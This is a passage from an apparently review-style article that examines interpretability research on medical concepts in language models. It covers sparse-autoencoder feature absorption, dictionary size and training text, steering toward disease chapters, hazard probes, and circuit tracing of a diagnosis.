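They also found the effect in Gemma 2 2B, where the broad concept was the first letter of a word. One feature fired on most of the tokens they examined that begin with S, but not on "short", which had its own feature. The "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe direction for S, but it fired about five times as strongly as the main feature, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. When they removed this component from the "short" feature, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect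 on the model's spelling of the word.

Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, and was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. Choosing a larger dictionary to find narrower diseases could therefore also leave more gaps in the broad features.

Spelling is a convenient test for absorption because the right answer is known for every token, but O'Neill and colleagues object that it is of little use in a specialised field. Absorption should have the same cause in medicine, since pneumonia always implies lung disease just as "short" always implies an initial S. But the spelling results cannot show how often it happens with medical concepts.

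### What appears as the dictionary grows

Templeton and colleagues compared dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose an immunology feature and examined the features whose directions had the highest cosine similarity with it.

The neighbours formed several clusters. One concerned people with weakened immune systems and the diseases that cause this. In one direction from there, the features concerned specific illnesses such as colds and flu, then immune responses, and then organ systems that the immune system affects. In another direction, they concerned microscopic parts of the immune system, such as immunoglobulins, and then techniques such as vaccination. A more distant cluster concerned immunity in the legal and social sense.

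This neighbourhood places diseases next to molecules and medical techniques, which a classification of diagnoses such as the ICD would keep apart or leave out. The legal cluster also suggests that a shared word, or a general idea of protection, can bring features together without any medical connection.

Larger dictionaries contained finer features, though the researchers counted them for San Francisco and not for immunology. The single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features that did not seem to have split from any feature in the smallest.

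Whether a concept has its own feature depended closely on how often it occurs in the training text. Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. A concept became more likely than not to have a feature at a frequency slightly below

1 / N

where N is the number of features in the dictionary that are in use. This can be far fewer than its nominal size. In the dictionary of 34 million, only about 12 million were in use.

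If the same rule holds for diseases in other models, a dictionary of 16,384 features would mostly cover concepts that occur at least once in about 16,000 tokens. A dictionary would need about 5 million features in use to cover a disease that comes up once in 5 million tokens. The smallest Gemma dictionaries, which most of the medical studies of Gemma 3 used, would lack features for many diseases, however much the model has learned about them.

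A dictionary may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own through a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues note that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Similarly, features for inflammation and for the pancreas could together represent pancreatitis.

A feature can be more specific when it fires strongly than when it fires weakly. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded most strongly to the bridge and weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. A heart-attack feature might likewise respond weakly to angina, which is chest pain from reduced blood flow to the heart. A study that counts every nonzero activation would then label it a heart-disease feature, while one that examines only the strongest examples would label it a heart-attack feature.

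### A dictionary trained only on medical text

Researchers can also obtain finer medical features by changing the text used to train the dictionaries. O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B on a collection of medical questions and answers containing about 50 million tokens. They compared these dictionaries, which had between about 16,000 and 1 million features, with general Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same design.

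The frequency rule suggests why this should help. Suppose a disease appears once in 5 million tokens of general text but once in 20,000 tokens of medical questions. A general dictionary would need about 5 million features in use before it was likely to include the disease, while a medical one would need only about 20,000.

The medical dictionaries' advantage in explained variation, about 15 to 20%, held at every number of active features the researchers compared. The language model's predictions also degraded less when the researchers replaced its activations with the ones the medical dictionaries rebuilt. A linear map predicted these dictionaries' rebuilding errors from the original activations less accurately, which suggests that they had missed fewer directions.

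To show what the features represent, the researchers list examples from both kinds of dictionary, with each automatic description's F1 in the detection test. This is a selection from their lists:

| Medical dictionary | F1 | Gemma Scope | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious mononucleosis | 1.00 | "get" and its variations | 0.99 |
| Femur in orthopaedic injuries | 1.00 | The word "often" | 0.98 |
| Negation or lack of association | 0.97 | Statistical measures such as mean and age | 0.97 |
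| "lapse" | 0.97 | "a" and "an" | 0.94 |
| Hair cells in the auditory system | 0.91 | Images and imaging in medical contexts | 0.91 |

The medical list is clearly more specific, but the researchers chose the examples. The medical list also includes a feature for conjunctions and prepositions that mark exceptions, and the general list includes one for medical imaging. The lists therefore do not show what share of either dictionary is clinical. The medical dictionary in the naming comparison was also larger, with about 65,000 features compared with 32,000 in the general one.

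The comparison may have favored the medical dictionaries because it used the kind of text they were trained on. The paper mentions no separate test set, and the naming evaluation processed 49 million tokens from the collection used for training. The researchers' largest dictionary had one feature for every 47 training tokens, so some of its features may fit patterns that would not recur in new text. A test on hospital notes would show whether the gain extends beyond exam questions.

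A feature's name can also suggest the wrong level. The "lapse" feature fires on both a prolapsed mitral valve and a prolapsed uterus. These are unrelated conditions in different organs, so the feature evidently responds to part of a word. "Relapse" and "collapse" might also activate it if the tokenizer splits them the same way.

The mononucleosis feature may have the same limitation despite its perfect score, since both of its printed examples contain the word "mononucleosis". Researchers could test whether the feature represents the disease by giving the model a case that describes the typical sore throat, swollen glands and positive antibody test without naming the disease.

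Both kinds of dictionary decompose activations from the same models, and whatever a Gemma 2 model represents about mononucleosis is in those activations whichever dictionary is used. The difference between the lists therefore comes from the dictionaries and their training text. A general dictionary full of words such as "often" is not evidence that the model divides medicine coarsely.

### Training broad and narrow features together

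Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, are an attempt to keep broad features intact while adding narrow ones. The dictionary consists of nested groups, and each group has to rebuild the activation without help from the features outside it. The main part of the training objective adds up the errors of all the groups:

Σⱼ ‖x − x̂(first mⱼ features)‖²

where m₁ < m₂ < … are the sizes of the groups. The smallest group has room only for broad features, and it cannot rely on narrow features that come later.

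The pneumonia example shows why this discourages absorption. Let the first group contain only the lung-disease feature and the second group add the pneumonia feature. If u and p have length one and are at right angles, the errors on a pneumonia text are:

| Invented dictionary | Error of first group | Error of both groups | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | ‖p‖² = 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Absorbed | ‖u + p‖² = 2 | 0 | 1 |

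The absorbed dictionary still uses one fewer active feature, but the gap now adds 1 to the error. Training should favor the hierarchical version as long as the penalty for an extra active feature is less than 1.

In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) applied this nested design to MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that writes reports on chest X-rays. They trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on the middle layer of its 7-billion-parameter language model. The nested design reconstructed the activations better than the two other designs they tried.

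GPT-4o then described the features and predicted when each would fire. Its predictions had an F1 above 0.75 for only 288 features (1.8%) and below 0.5, the level of guessing, for 46%. The high-scoring features ranged from clinical concepts, such as a twisted or calcified aorta (0.89) and the placement or removal of chest tubes (0.96), to the single word "however" in the findings (0.93).

Nesting did not prevent apparent duplicates. Among the 61 features with an F1 above 0.85, Bouzid and colleagues found seven cases of repetition. For example, two features had nearly the same description, the presence of atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung). They may be true duplicates, or the descriptions may be too vague to show a difference, such as one feature responding to the left lung and the other to the right, or one to new cases and the other to old ones.

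The scores support the idea that descriptions are often too broad. Recall was consistently higher than precision, so the descriptions matched many texts on which the features did not fire. GPT-4o also saw only the text, not the X-ray, so a feature that depends on the size or position of something in the image could have received a general description or a poor score. The features may therefore make finer distinctions than their descriptions suggest.

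*Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also uses nested dictionaries to find signs of future disease, because the standard TopK design tended to produce only narrow features. It applies them to reports, abdominal scans and laboratory results, each first compressed by another model into a list of numbers. One of the 3,315 features from the reports represents liver cirrhosis together with varices, the swollen veins that cirrhosis can cause, and was associated with 39 of 141 later diagnoses. This feature is broader than a single diagnosis and much narrower than an organ system, a level of detail that neither disease names nor ICD chapters would have suggested.

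### Do two dictionaries divide medicine in the same way?

Training a second dictionary on the same activations often produces different features, which suggests that the divisions do not come from the model alone. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that dictionaries with the same training data but different random starting values learn substantially different features. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* cites their work as finding that 30% of features reappear. In that paper's own small model of coded health records, only 21% of features had a close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) across three random starts.

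Vaidyanathan and colleagues found much better agreement between dictionaries for whole disease chapters. They first studied II-Medical-8B with a dictionary from Qwen3-8B-Base, the base model of the same family, then trained a new one on II-Medical-8B's own activations. The chapter directions from the two dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of 0.835 (range 0.784 to 0.865). Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. The researchers conclude that the concept centers do not depend on the dictionary used to find them.

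We can learn little about the features from this agreement, because a chapter direction is just the difference between the average rebuilt activations inside and outside the chapter. If two dictionaries both rebuild the activations well, both directions will be close to the same difference in the original activations, even if one dictionary has separate features for heart attacks and heart failure while the other has features for chest pain, breathlessness and heart drugs.

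The chapter directions are therefore stable mostly because they do not depend on how a dictionary divides the chapter. The similarity might have been higher if the older dictionary had matched II-Medical-8B better. To test stability at a finer level, researchers could train several dictionaries and count how many contain a feature for a given disease. A heart-attack feature that appears in nine of ten dictionaries would be better evidence that the model itself distinguishes heart attacks from other conditions than one that appears in only two.

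### Below the disease chapter

Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose 17 broad chapters partly because they doubted that the models' activations distinguish single ICD codes. They also expected absorption to be worst for narrow concepts. These are reasonable grounds for starting with chapters, but the study leaves open whether the activations do distinguish single codes.

Wu and colleagues worked with individual codes, but their encoder had been trained to assign those codes. Finding distinctions between individual codes in a general language model would be more informative, because it would not have been trained to make them.

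A test of narrower codes would need different comparison notes. Suppose a collection has 1,000 circulatory notes, 200 of them about heart attacks, and 7,600 notes from other chapters. A feature for circulatory disease in general fires equally strongly on all 1,000 and never on the rest. If a researcher tests it as a heart-attack feature against all other notes, its AUC is

(7,600 + 0.5 × 800) / 8,400 ≈ 0.95

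although it cannot distinguish a heart attack from any other circulatory disease. Tested only against the other 800 circulatory notes, it would have an AUC of 0.5. Researchers should therefore compare each code with its closest relatives, such as heart attacks with heart failure.

Some ICD codes also combine medical and administrative information. In ICD-9, code 410.71 means a particular kind of heart attack during the initial episode of care. A model could represent the heart attack, its type and the timing separately and have no feature for the combination. The missing feature would then be due more to how ICD-9 groups information than to a gap in what the model represents.

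Even the ICD's chapters do not always follow medical practice. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues selected orthopaedic conversations for a study with clinicians, they had to exclude fractures because the ICD puts them in the chapter on injuries. An orthopaedic surgeon would hardly consider fractures a separate field. A model that learned from textbooks and clinical articles might group them with other bone problems, which would be an error under labels based on ICD chapters.

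Researchers could test the shape of the hierarchy by computing a direction for every disease with enough notes and comparing the distances between directions with the distances between diseases in the ICD. If the two match, heart attack and heart failure should be closer to each other than either is to asthma. Repeating the comparison with diseases grouped by medical specialty, cause or treatment would show which grouping fits the model best.

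### Grouping drugs, diseases and ages without a dictionary

*Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) compared two ways of grouping drugs, by the medical specialty that uses them and by their mechanism, or how they act in the body. Metoprolol and timolol share a mechanism, since both are beta blockers, but doctors mainly prescribe metoprolol for the heart and timolol as eye drops for glaucoma.

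The researchers gave models short prompts about different drugs and recorded the activations at every layer. They reduced these to 30 dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar points close together. Then they measured how well the drugs formed groups with the silhouette score,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is a drug's average distance to others in its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap. The best layer of each model gave these scores:

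| Model | Grouped by specialty | Grouped by mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.19 ± 0.13 | 0.07 ± 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.05 ± 0.12 | 0.03 ± 0.09 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 ± 0.10 | −0.01 ± 0.08 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.06 ± 0.07 | 0.03 ± 0.06 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.07 ± 0.07 | 0.07 ± 0.07 |

Marinescu and colleagues conclude that drugs cluster better by specialty in most models, especially in Llama. The error ranges overlap in every row and most scores are close to zero, but the direction of the difference is fairly consistent. Specialty also scored higher in all six medical models the researchers tested, with the largest gap in HuatuoGPT (0.26 against 0.11). Several of these models are derived from Llama, so their results are not independent.

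Stronger grouping by specialty would make sense for a model that learns from text, because drugs for the same patients tend to appear in the same documents. It would also fit the idea that the models group medical concepts partly by context of use. But the score can depend on the number and size of the groups in each scheme, so a comparison with randomly assigned groups of the same sizes would strengthen the result.

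The researchers also mapped the layers that process each kind of medical knowledge. They combined the clustering with three other measures: how sensitive the output is to each layer's weights, how much the answer worsens without the layer, and whether copying in the layer's output from another prompt changes the answer. Most of the evidence pointed to the first half of the network in Llama 3.3 70B, but to the second half in Qwen 32B and GPT-OSS 120B. Features of a given level therefore have no common depth across these models.

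Even within one model, the map depends on how clustering is measured. It places knowledge about drugs in layers 15 to 45 of Llama, but the drugs formed the clearest groups at layers 75 and 78. These layers differ mainly because the map uses the layers where clustering improves fastest.

Some medical attributes, such as age and disease stage, vary continuously. In Llama's activations, Marinescu and colleagues found a jump between ages 17 and 18, which probably reflects the distinction between minors and adults. They also found that late stages of Parkinson's disease could lie closer to the healthy state than earlier stages did. This pattern could come from the UMAP projection, which does not reliably preserve larger distances. Checking the original activations would show whether the model represents the course of the disease this way.

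### Models trained on coded health records

Models trained on sequences of diagnoses, prescriptions and test results are a useful comparison because each token stands for a medical event, so their features cannot respond to a piece of a word such as "lapse".

*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* examines FlatASCEND, a model with only 14.5 million parameters. Almost half of the features at layer 0 fired on a single type of token, compared with only 0.5% at layer 6. The share confined to a single category, such as medications or laboratory tests, fell from 85.3% to 4.4%. The researchers describe this as a progression from detecting tokens to representing clinical concepts.

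However, a feature can fire on many types of token and still represent a narrow concept. One feature at layer 6 fired on benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, a combination typical of sedated patients on a ventilator in intensive care. Activations at later layers also contain more information about earlier events, so a feature for one narrow condition could fire on almost any token that follows the diagnosis.

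*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined another model of this kind, trained on MIMIC-IV records. The model's features formed a clinical classification distinct from the ICD, organised partly by how common each concept was. This resembles the frequency rule in Claude 3 Sonnet. Some single features seemed to match known syndromes (sets of symptoms and findings that occur together), and the model built these from simpler features in earlier layers.

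The researchers also report that the features' activations align with ICD-based disease labels that they had held back for testing. This is weak evidence that a model divides medicine as the ICD does, because features that follow a different classification can also predict ICD labels. For instance, a feature for sedated patients on a ventilator would fire often for people with severe pneumonia and so predict that diagnosis, although the ICD has no disease category for sedation in intensive care.

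## Does the model use these features when it answers?

Three studies from 2026 examined whether models use the medical information in their activations to make decisions, and their results seem to conflict. Vaidyanathan and colleagues pushed models towards a patient's disease chapter, which made the right answer more likely. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues detected dangerous cases from a model's activations but mostly failed to make the model act on that information. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that the medical features they studied were inactive at the point where the model chose its answer.

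Much of the conflict arises because the studies changed different things, at different places in the model and by different amounts. They also do not show how much models rely on medical features when nobody intervenes.

### Pushing a model towards the right chapter

Vaidyanathan and colleagues gave each model a discharge summary and a list of 17 ICD chapters with answer letters, and asked for the chapter of the main diagnosis. They steered at the last token of the prompt, along the unit-length direction for the note's true chapter. They tried strengths from 1 to 100, with both signs, at every layer, then chose the best combination on half of the notes and measured its effect on the other half. In Qwen3-8B-Base, steering raised the average probability of the right letter by 0.0685, from 0.376 to about 0.44, compared with 0.06 for guessing.

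| Model | Probability before | Change with chapter direction | Advantage over random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.376 | +0.0685 | +0.044 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 0.465 | +0.0515 | +0.033 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 0.422 | +0.0692 | +0.094 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.581 | +0.0406 | +0.057 |
| II-Medical-8B | 0.111 | +0.0780 | +0.064 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.099 | +0.0058 | +0.041 |
| Gemma 3 4B, chat | 0.443 | +0.0154 | +0.011 |
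| MedGemma 4B | 0.483 | +0.0057 | −0.003 |
| Gemma 3 27B, base | 0.321 | +0.0015 | +0.033 |
| Gemma 3 27B, chat | 0.553 | +0.0014 | 0.000 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.496 | +0.0193 | +0.025 |

A push could raise the probability for reasons unrelated to the disease, so the researchers ran four controls:

| Control | What they did | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Built directions from random groups of notes | The procedure produces helpful directions even without real disease groups |
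| Wrong chapter | Added the direction of a different chapter | Any push towards medicine helps |
| Random direction | Added a random direction of the same length | Any disturbance of that size helps |
| Answer letter | Added the direction that most directly favours the right letter | The chapter direction merely promotes a letter |

In most models, random directions helped less than the chapter direction or hurt performance. The answer-letter direction did not reproduce the effect, and in Qwen3-8B-Base it was almost at a right angle to the chapter directions. The paper gives no figures for shuffled labels or wrong chapters in this task. The wrong-chapter figures would be particularly useful because they would test whether the effect is specific to one group of diseases.

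The effect is much weaker in the Gemma models. For both general Gemma 3 27B models, the 95% confidence interval includes zero. In MedGemma 4B, random directions helped slightly more than the chapter direction. The researchers attribute this to the dictionary, which they borrowed from Gemma 3. But the chapter direction also shows no advantage over random directions in the chat version of Gemma 3 27B, whose dictionary matches the model.

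The advantage over random directions can overstate the chapter direction's own effect. In the base version of Gemma 3 4B, the chapter direction raised the probability by only 0.006, while random directions lowered it by 0.035, so most of the reported advantage of 0.041 comes from that drop. A direction along which activations naturally vary may lower the probability less than a random one, whether or not it represents the right disease. This is another reason to compare the chapter direction with directions for wrong chapters.

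The prompt may also have affected the results. As printed, its answer options repeat the mismatched names and code ranges from the paper's list of chapters. If the experiment used this version, 11 of the 17 options paired one chapter's name with another chapter's codes, and the push may have worked partly by resolving that ambiguity.

The effect also depended on how the researchers built the direction. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the plain difference between average activations, without a dictionary, added at most 0.003, while the dictionary version added up to 0.038 in the same test. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that the plain difference includes patterns that accompany a chapter but do not affect the answer. If so, much of what distinguishes a cardiac note inside the model has little influence on this task.

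A model can carry information about the disease and still answer badly. II-Medical-8B gave the same letter for about 98% of the notes and was right on only 6.2%, yet just before the answer, its activations separated the chapters more clearly than those of any other model in the study. In a separate test, adding the right direction recovered some of the information missing from its answers, raising the probability of the correct letter from 0.062 to 0.135, while random directions raised it by 0.016.

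### Free-text diagnoses and role prompts

A hospital often knows which department is treating a patient before the model receives any text. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore tested whether a push towards the matching chapter improves diagnoses that the model writes in its own words. They kept the push active at every generated token, for 1,624 notes per model. The paper reports the net gain and the number of answers that changed between right and wrong, from which the two middle columns follow:

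| Model | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Net gain per 100 notes | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 46 | 28 | 1.1 | 0.047 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 87 | 49 | 2.3 | 0.001 |
| Gemma 3 4B, chat | 69 | 49 | 1.2 | 0.080 |

Pushing the model in random directions did not help, and pushing it toward the wrong chapter made the answers worse, which suggests the effect is specific to the disease group. But the gains were small, even though the researchers used the true chapter to choose the push and scored only whether the diagnosis fell into that chapter.

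The chapter directions also remain active while a model writes. Over answers of up to 2,000 tokens, activations pointed further along the true chapter's direction than along the average chapter's. But a text about a heart patient keeps mentioning the heart, so this doesn't show that the direction guides the writing.

Researchers can also give a model the same information about the department in the prompt. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues assigned models a role in the matching specialty, accuracy on the letter task rose by 2.9 to 11.2 percentage points in ten models, and the activations moved further along the matching direction. A conflicting specialty changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points in the Qwen models and about 2 points in the Gemma chat models. The researchers conclude that the models rely on their own clinical concepts over an assigned role. Another possible explanation is that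 the discharge summary, which states the diagnosis, provides much better evidence than the role does.

The matching role gives the model a hint about the answer, so some gain in accuracy is unsurprising. The role could also raise accuracy and change the activations through separate effects. Researchers could test whether it works through the chapter direction by assigning the role while holding the activation along that direction at the value it had without the role. If the gain disappeared, the direction would be part of the explanation.

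### What the clinicians preferred

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested whether the chapter directions predict which answers clinicians prefer. Qwen3.5-27B answered questions about bones, joints and muscles with no role, as a specialist in that field, and as a specialist in another field. For each answer, they measured how strongly the musculoskeletal direction stood out from the other chapter directions, averaged over all tokens. They predicted that raters would prefer the answer with the higher value. A senior orthopaedic resident and a medical student compared the answers without knowing which role the model had been given.

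Excluding ties, the prediction was right in 55.7% of 194 judgments, which is compatible with chance (p = 0.13). Agreement rose to 66.0% in the half with the largest differences in activation, which implies about 45% in the other half, and to 76.0% (38 of 50) in the top quarter. The paper does not list this split by size of difference among its planned analyses. Both raters judged the same pairs, so the judgments are not fully independent.

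Even a reliable prediction would not show that the direction improves answers, because the researchers did not steer the model here. An answer that strays into another specialty will score lower on the musculoskeletal direction, and a clinician may also dislike it for straying. For example, a rater found that one answer about a patient with back pain, from a model in the role of another specialist, overemphasized cancer and blood diseases.

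The prediction was right most often, in 64.3% of judgments, when the raters compared answers without a role to answers from the wrong specialist. It was right in only 48.4% when they compared answers without a role to answers from the matching specialist. In that second comparison, the raters preferred the answers without a role by 41 to 23. Their comments suggest they did so partly because the specialist role led the model to invent details such as a patient's vital signs. All of these results come from 38 conversations in one specialty.

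### Hazards that a probe finds and the model misses

Basu and colleagues gave models 400 patient messages and case descriptions and asked them to judge, in free text, whether each described a hazard that required action. Physicians had classified 144 of the cases as hazards, such as a severe allergic reaction or a dangerous drug combination. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an older chat model from Alibaba, detected 65 of them (45%). A probe trained on the same model's activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. The researchers describe the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions.

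That figure overstates the gap. It subtracts a detection rate from an AUC, which measures how well the probe ranks cases, not what share of hazards it finds. The detection rate also depends on searching the answers for phrases such as "call 911" or "urgent care", which a good answer to one of the 21 privacy cases, for instance, might not contain. When the researchers refined the search, the model's detection rate rose to 73%.

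The probe also had an unintended clue. A physician had written 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from a public insurance programme. A classifier that recognised only the source of a text, and nothing about its medical content, would have an AUC of

(132/144 + 188/256) / 2 ≈ 0.83

Basu and colleagues do not report this baseline, but readers can calculate it from the paper's case counts. The paper also does not report the probe's results within each source.

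The source cannot explain the whole result, however. Of all the pairs of one hazard and one harmless case, about 24% consist of two physician-written cases. Even if all the probe's ranking errors were among them, its AUC within the physician-written cases would still be about

1 − (1 − 0.982) / 0.243 ≈ 0.93

This calculation assumes that the reported AUC compares all 400 cases together. By the same reasoning, the AUC for the real messages, which included only 12 hazards, could be as low as 0.71. The probe seems to detect more than a message's source, but its usefulness on real messages is uncertain.

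The probe may still be detecting mostly vocabulary. Its AUC was already 0.964 at the first layer, where averaged activations are close to word counts. Words such as "overdose" or "swelling" could separate many of the cases. If so, the probe would show only that the text contains the warning signs, not that the model has assessed the danger.

### Attempts to correct the missed hazards

Basu and colleagues tried four kinds of intervention. One used Steerling-8B, a model that passes information through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts that users can turn up or down. The others used Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the best results, plus one random control:

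| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off hazard concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Turning off random concepts in Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Changing 20 sparse-autoencoder features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting Qwen's activation at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Shifting Qwen's activation at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

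The concept layer offered little control. Turning hazard concepts off corrected more missed hazards than turning them on, and turning off random concepts had a similar effect. More than 99.9% of the concept activations were below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the layer probably contributed little to the answers.

The two shifts in Qwen use nearly the same method at neighbouring layers. Both add the difference between the average activations of detected and missed hazards to the last token. At strength 5, a random direction corrected 3 missed hazards and lost 9 correct detections, so the calculated direction seems to matter. The best result came at strength 10, for which there is no comparison with a random direction. The researchers also tested the direction on the same cases they used to build it, which may have inflated the result.

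The paper does not report how these shifts affected the 256 harmless cases. A shift that made the model recommend urgent care for everyone would also correct missed hazards. Without the number of new false alarms, we cannot tell whether the shifts improved the model's judgment or only made it more cautious.

The zero result for sparse-autoencoder features is weak evidence against features in general, because the dictionary was poor. Basu and colleagues trained its 16,384 features on only 62,662 tokens, fewer than four per feature, whereas O'Neill and colleagues used about 50 million tokens for their medical dictionaries. An average of 1,455 features in Basu's dictionary were active on each token, compared with 100 in the Qwen3-8B dictionary that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used, so each feature could carry only a small part of the information. Basu and colleagues changed 20 of the 3,695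 features they found to be associated with hazards, and some of the 3,695 may reflect only the source of the text.

A result of exactly zero could also mean that the edit did not take effect. The method replaces an activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, which normally disturbs a model at least a little. Yet no hazard changed from missed to detected or the reverse, even when the researchers changed random features. They report neither the reconstruction error nor a check that the edit altered the activations.

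Vaidyanathan and colleagues had a similar problem with Gemma 3 4B. A push large enough for a Qwen model changed only 13 of 1,624 answers, about as many as a random push. When they scaled the push to match Gemma's much larger activations, 118 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Separate evidence suggests that models can extract warning signs without using them well. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models growing portions of conversations between triage nurses and patients. The models' agreement with the correct urgency level was generally no better after the whole conversation than after the first four turns, and deleting later turns hardly affected it. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both found red flags in those later turns when asked to list them.

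In the four open models, the probability of the correct urgency level fell as the conversation went on, typically by a factor of two to six. These results make it plausible that triage would improve if models used the available information better, and not only if they detected it better. Srirag and colleagues did not examine activations, so the results do not show where in the model the evidence loses its influence.

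### Medical features at the moment of choice

Fraile Navarro and colleagues began with a difference in accuracy between two answer formats. In the conversational cases, Gemma 3 4B was right 55% of the time when it had to choose one of four letters and 72% when it could answer freely. Gemma 3 12B did better with letters, at 82% compared with 72% in free text. Qwen3-8B also did worse in free text, but the difference was small and not significant. The clinical text was the same in both formats, so the researchers looked for where in the models the difference arises.

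High accuracy is easier to reach here because many cases have two acceptable answers. A model that always recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours would be right in 38 of the 60 cases (63%), more often than Gemma 3 4B when it answered with letters. Randomly reassigning the letters to the four options raised Gemma's accuracy from 55% to 70%, so some of its errors came from matching recommendations to letters rather than from assessing the patient.

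To locate information about urgency, the researchers trained probes to tell whether emergency care was an acceptable answer. One set used the highest value of each sparse-autoencoder feature anywhere in the patient's story, and the other used the features at the last token before the answer. The AUCs were:

| Model | Story, letter format | Story, free text | Last token, letter format | Last token, free text |
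|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 | 0.962 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.485 |

The three general medical features selected for each model fired on the story but had a strength of zero at the last token of the letter prompt in all 60 cases. The natural-language autoencoder for Gemma 3 12B gave a similar result. In every case, its text for the end of the patient's message was mainly about medicine, while its text for the last token of the letter prompt was mainly about the multiple-choice format, with medicine secondary.

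The researchers also calculated how strongly each feature directly favours an answer letter:

contribution = f × (d · u)

Here f is the feature's strength at the last token, d is its direction, and u is the direction that raises the letter's probability. In both Gemma models, features that peak on the answer options accounted for more than 91% of the total absolute contribution. The medical features had zero strength at the last token, so their contribution was necessarily zero.

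Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the models process the patient's story similarly in both formats, and that the main difference is in how they turn it into an answer. The drop in AUC does not by itself support this conclusion, because it is about as large in free text, where there are no answer options. The drop also comes from comparing the highest values over a whole story with the values at a single token.

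Medical features can affect the answer even if they are inactive at the last token, where the answer begins. A transformer's attention heads can bring in information from earlier tokens at every layer, including the layers after the one the researchers examined. The answer can therefore depend on a feature that was active only earlier, on a phrase such as "crushing chest pain."

For example, the probe for Qwen3-8B performed at chance at the last token, yet in the letter format the model correctly recommended monitoring at home in 5 of the 8 cases where that was the only acceptable answer. Its answers therefore varied with urgency, so the model must have used information that the probe missed, perhaps in a later layer or in the 34% of the activation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

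In Gemma 3 4B, the study's researchers removed three features tied to the answer options and, in a separate test, pushed against the average difference between the two formats. Neither intervention targeted the medical features. At most 2 of the 60 answers changed. The part removed averaged only about 0.4% of the activation's length, and the strongest push was about 7%, so the edits may have been too small to have much effect.

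In the earlier test on the same model, removing the medical features lowered accuracy only on medical exam questions. That result is more informative because it is direct evidence that medical features can affect the model's answers, although exam questions are a different task from triage.

### A diagnosis traced step by step

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published in its Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2025, traces a medical inference inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has pain in the upper right abdomen, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver values. The model has to suggest one other symptom to ask about.

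Features for these findings activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy not named in the prompt. The pre-eclampsia features then activated features for other signs of the disease, including visual problems and protein in the urine, the model's two most likely answers. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct diseases, the main alternative explanation, were also active.

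The researchers then suppressed the pre-eclampsia features. The features for further signs of pre-eclampsia switched off, and the most likely answer became a question about reduced appetite, which is a medically sensible change because that symptom fits gallbladder disease. The word "pre-eclampsia" never appeared, so the features could not simply have been detecting it. They seem to represent a suspected diagnosis.

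A few traced examples cannot show how often the model reasons like this. Some of the interventions may also have been unnaturally strong. When the same researchers studied a different mechanism, which controls whether the model declines to answer, they had to change features by much more than their normal activations to get interesting effects. They took this as a sign that the features captured only part of the mechanism.

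### Why the results differ

Token position explains the most obvious conflict. Vaidyanathan and colleagues added information at the last token, where the answer forms, whether or not the model would normally have it there. Their result shows that later layers respond to the added direction, which is possible even if the features that Fraile Navarro and colleagues followed are inactive at that token. That inactivity shows only that these particular features do not supply the information at that point.

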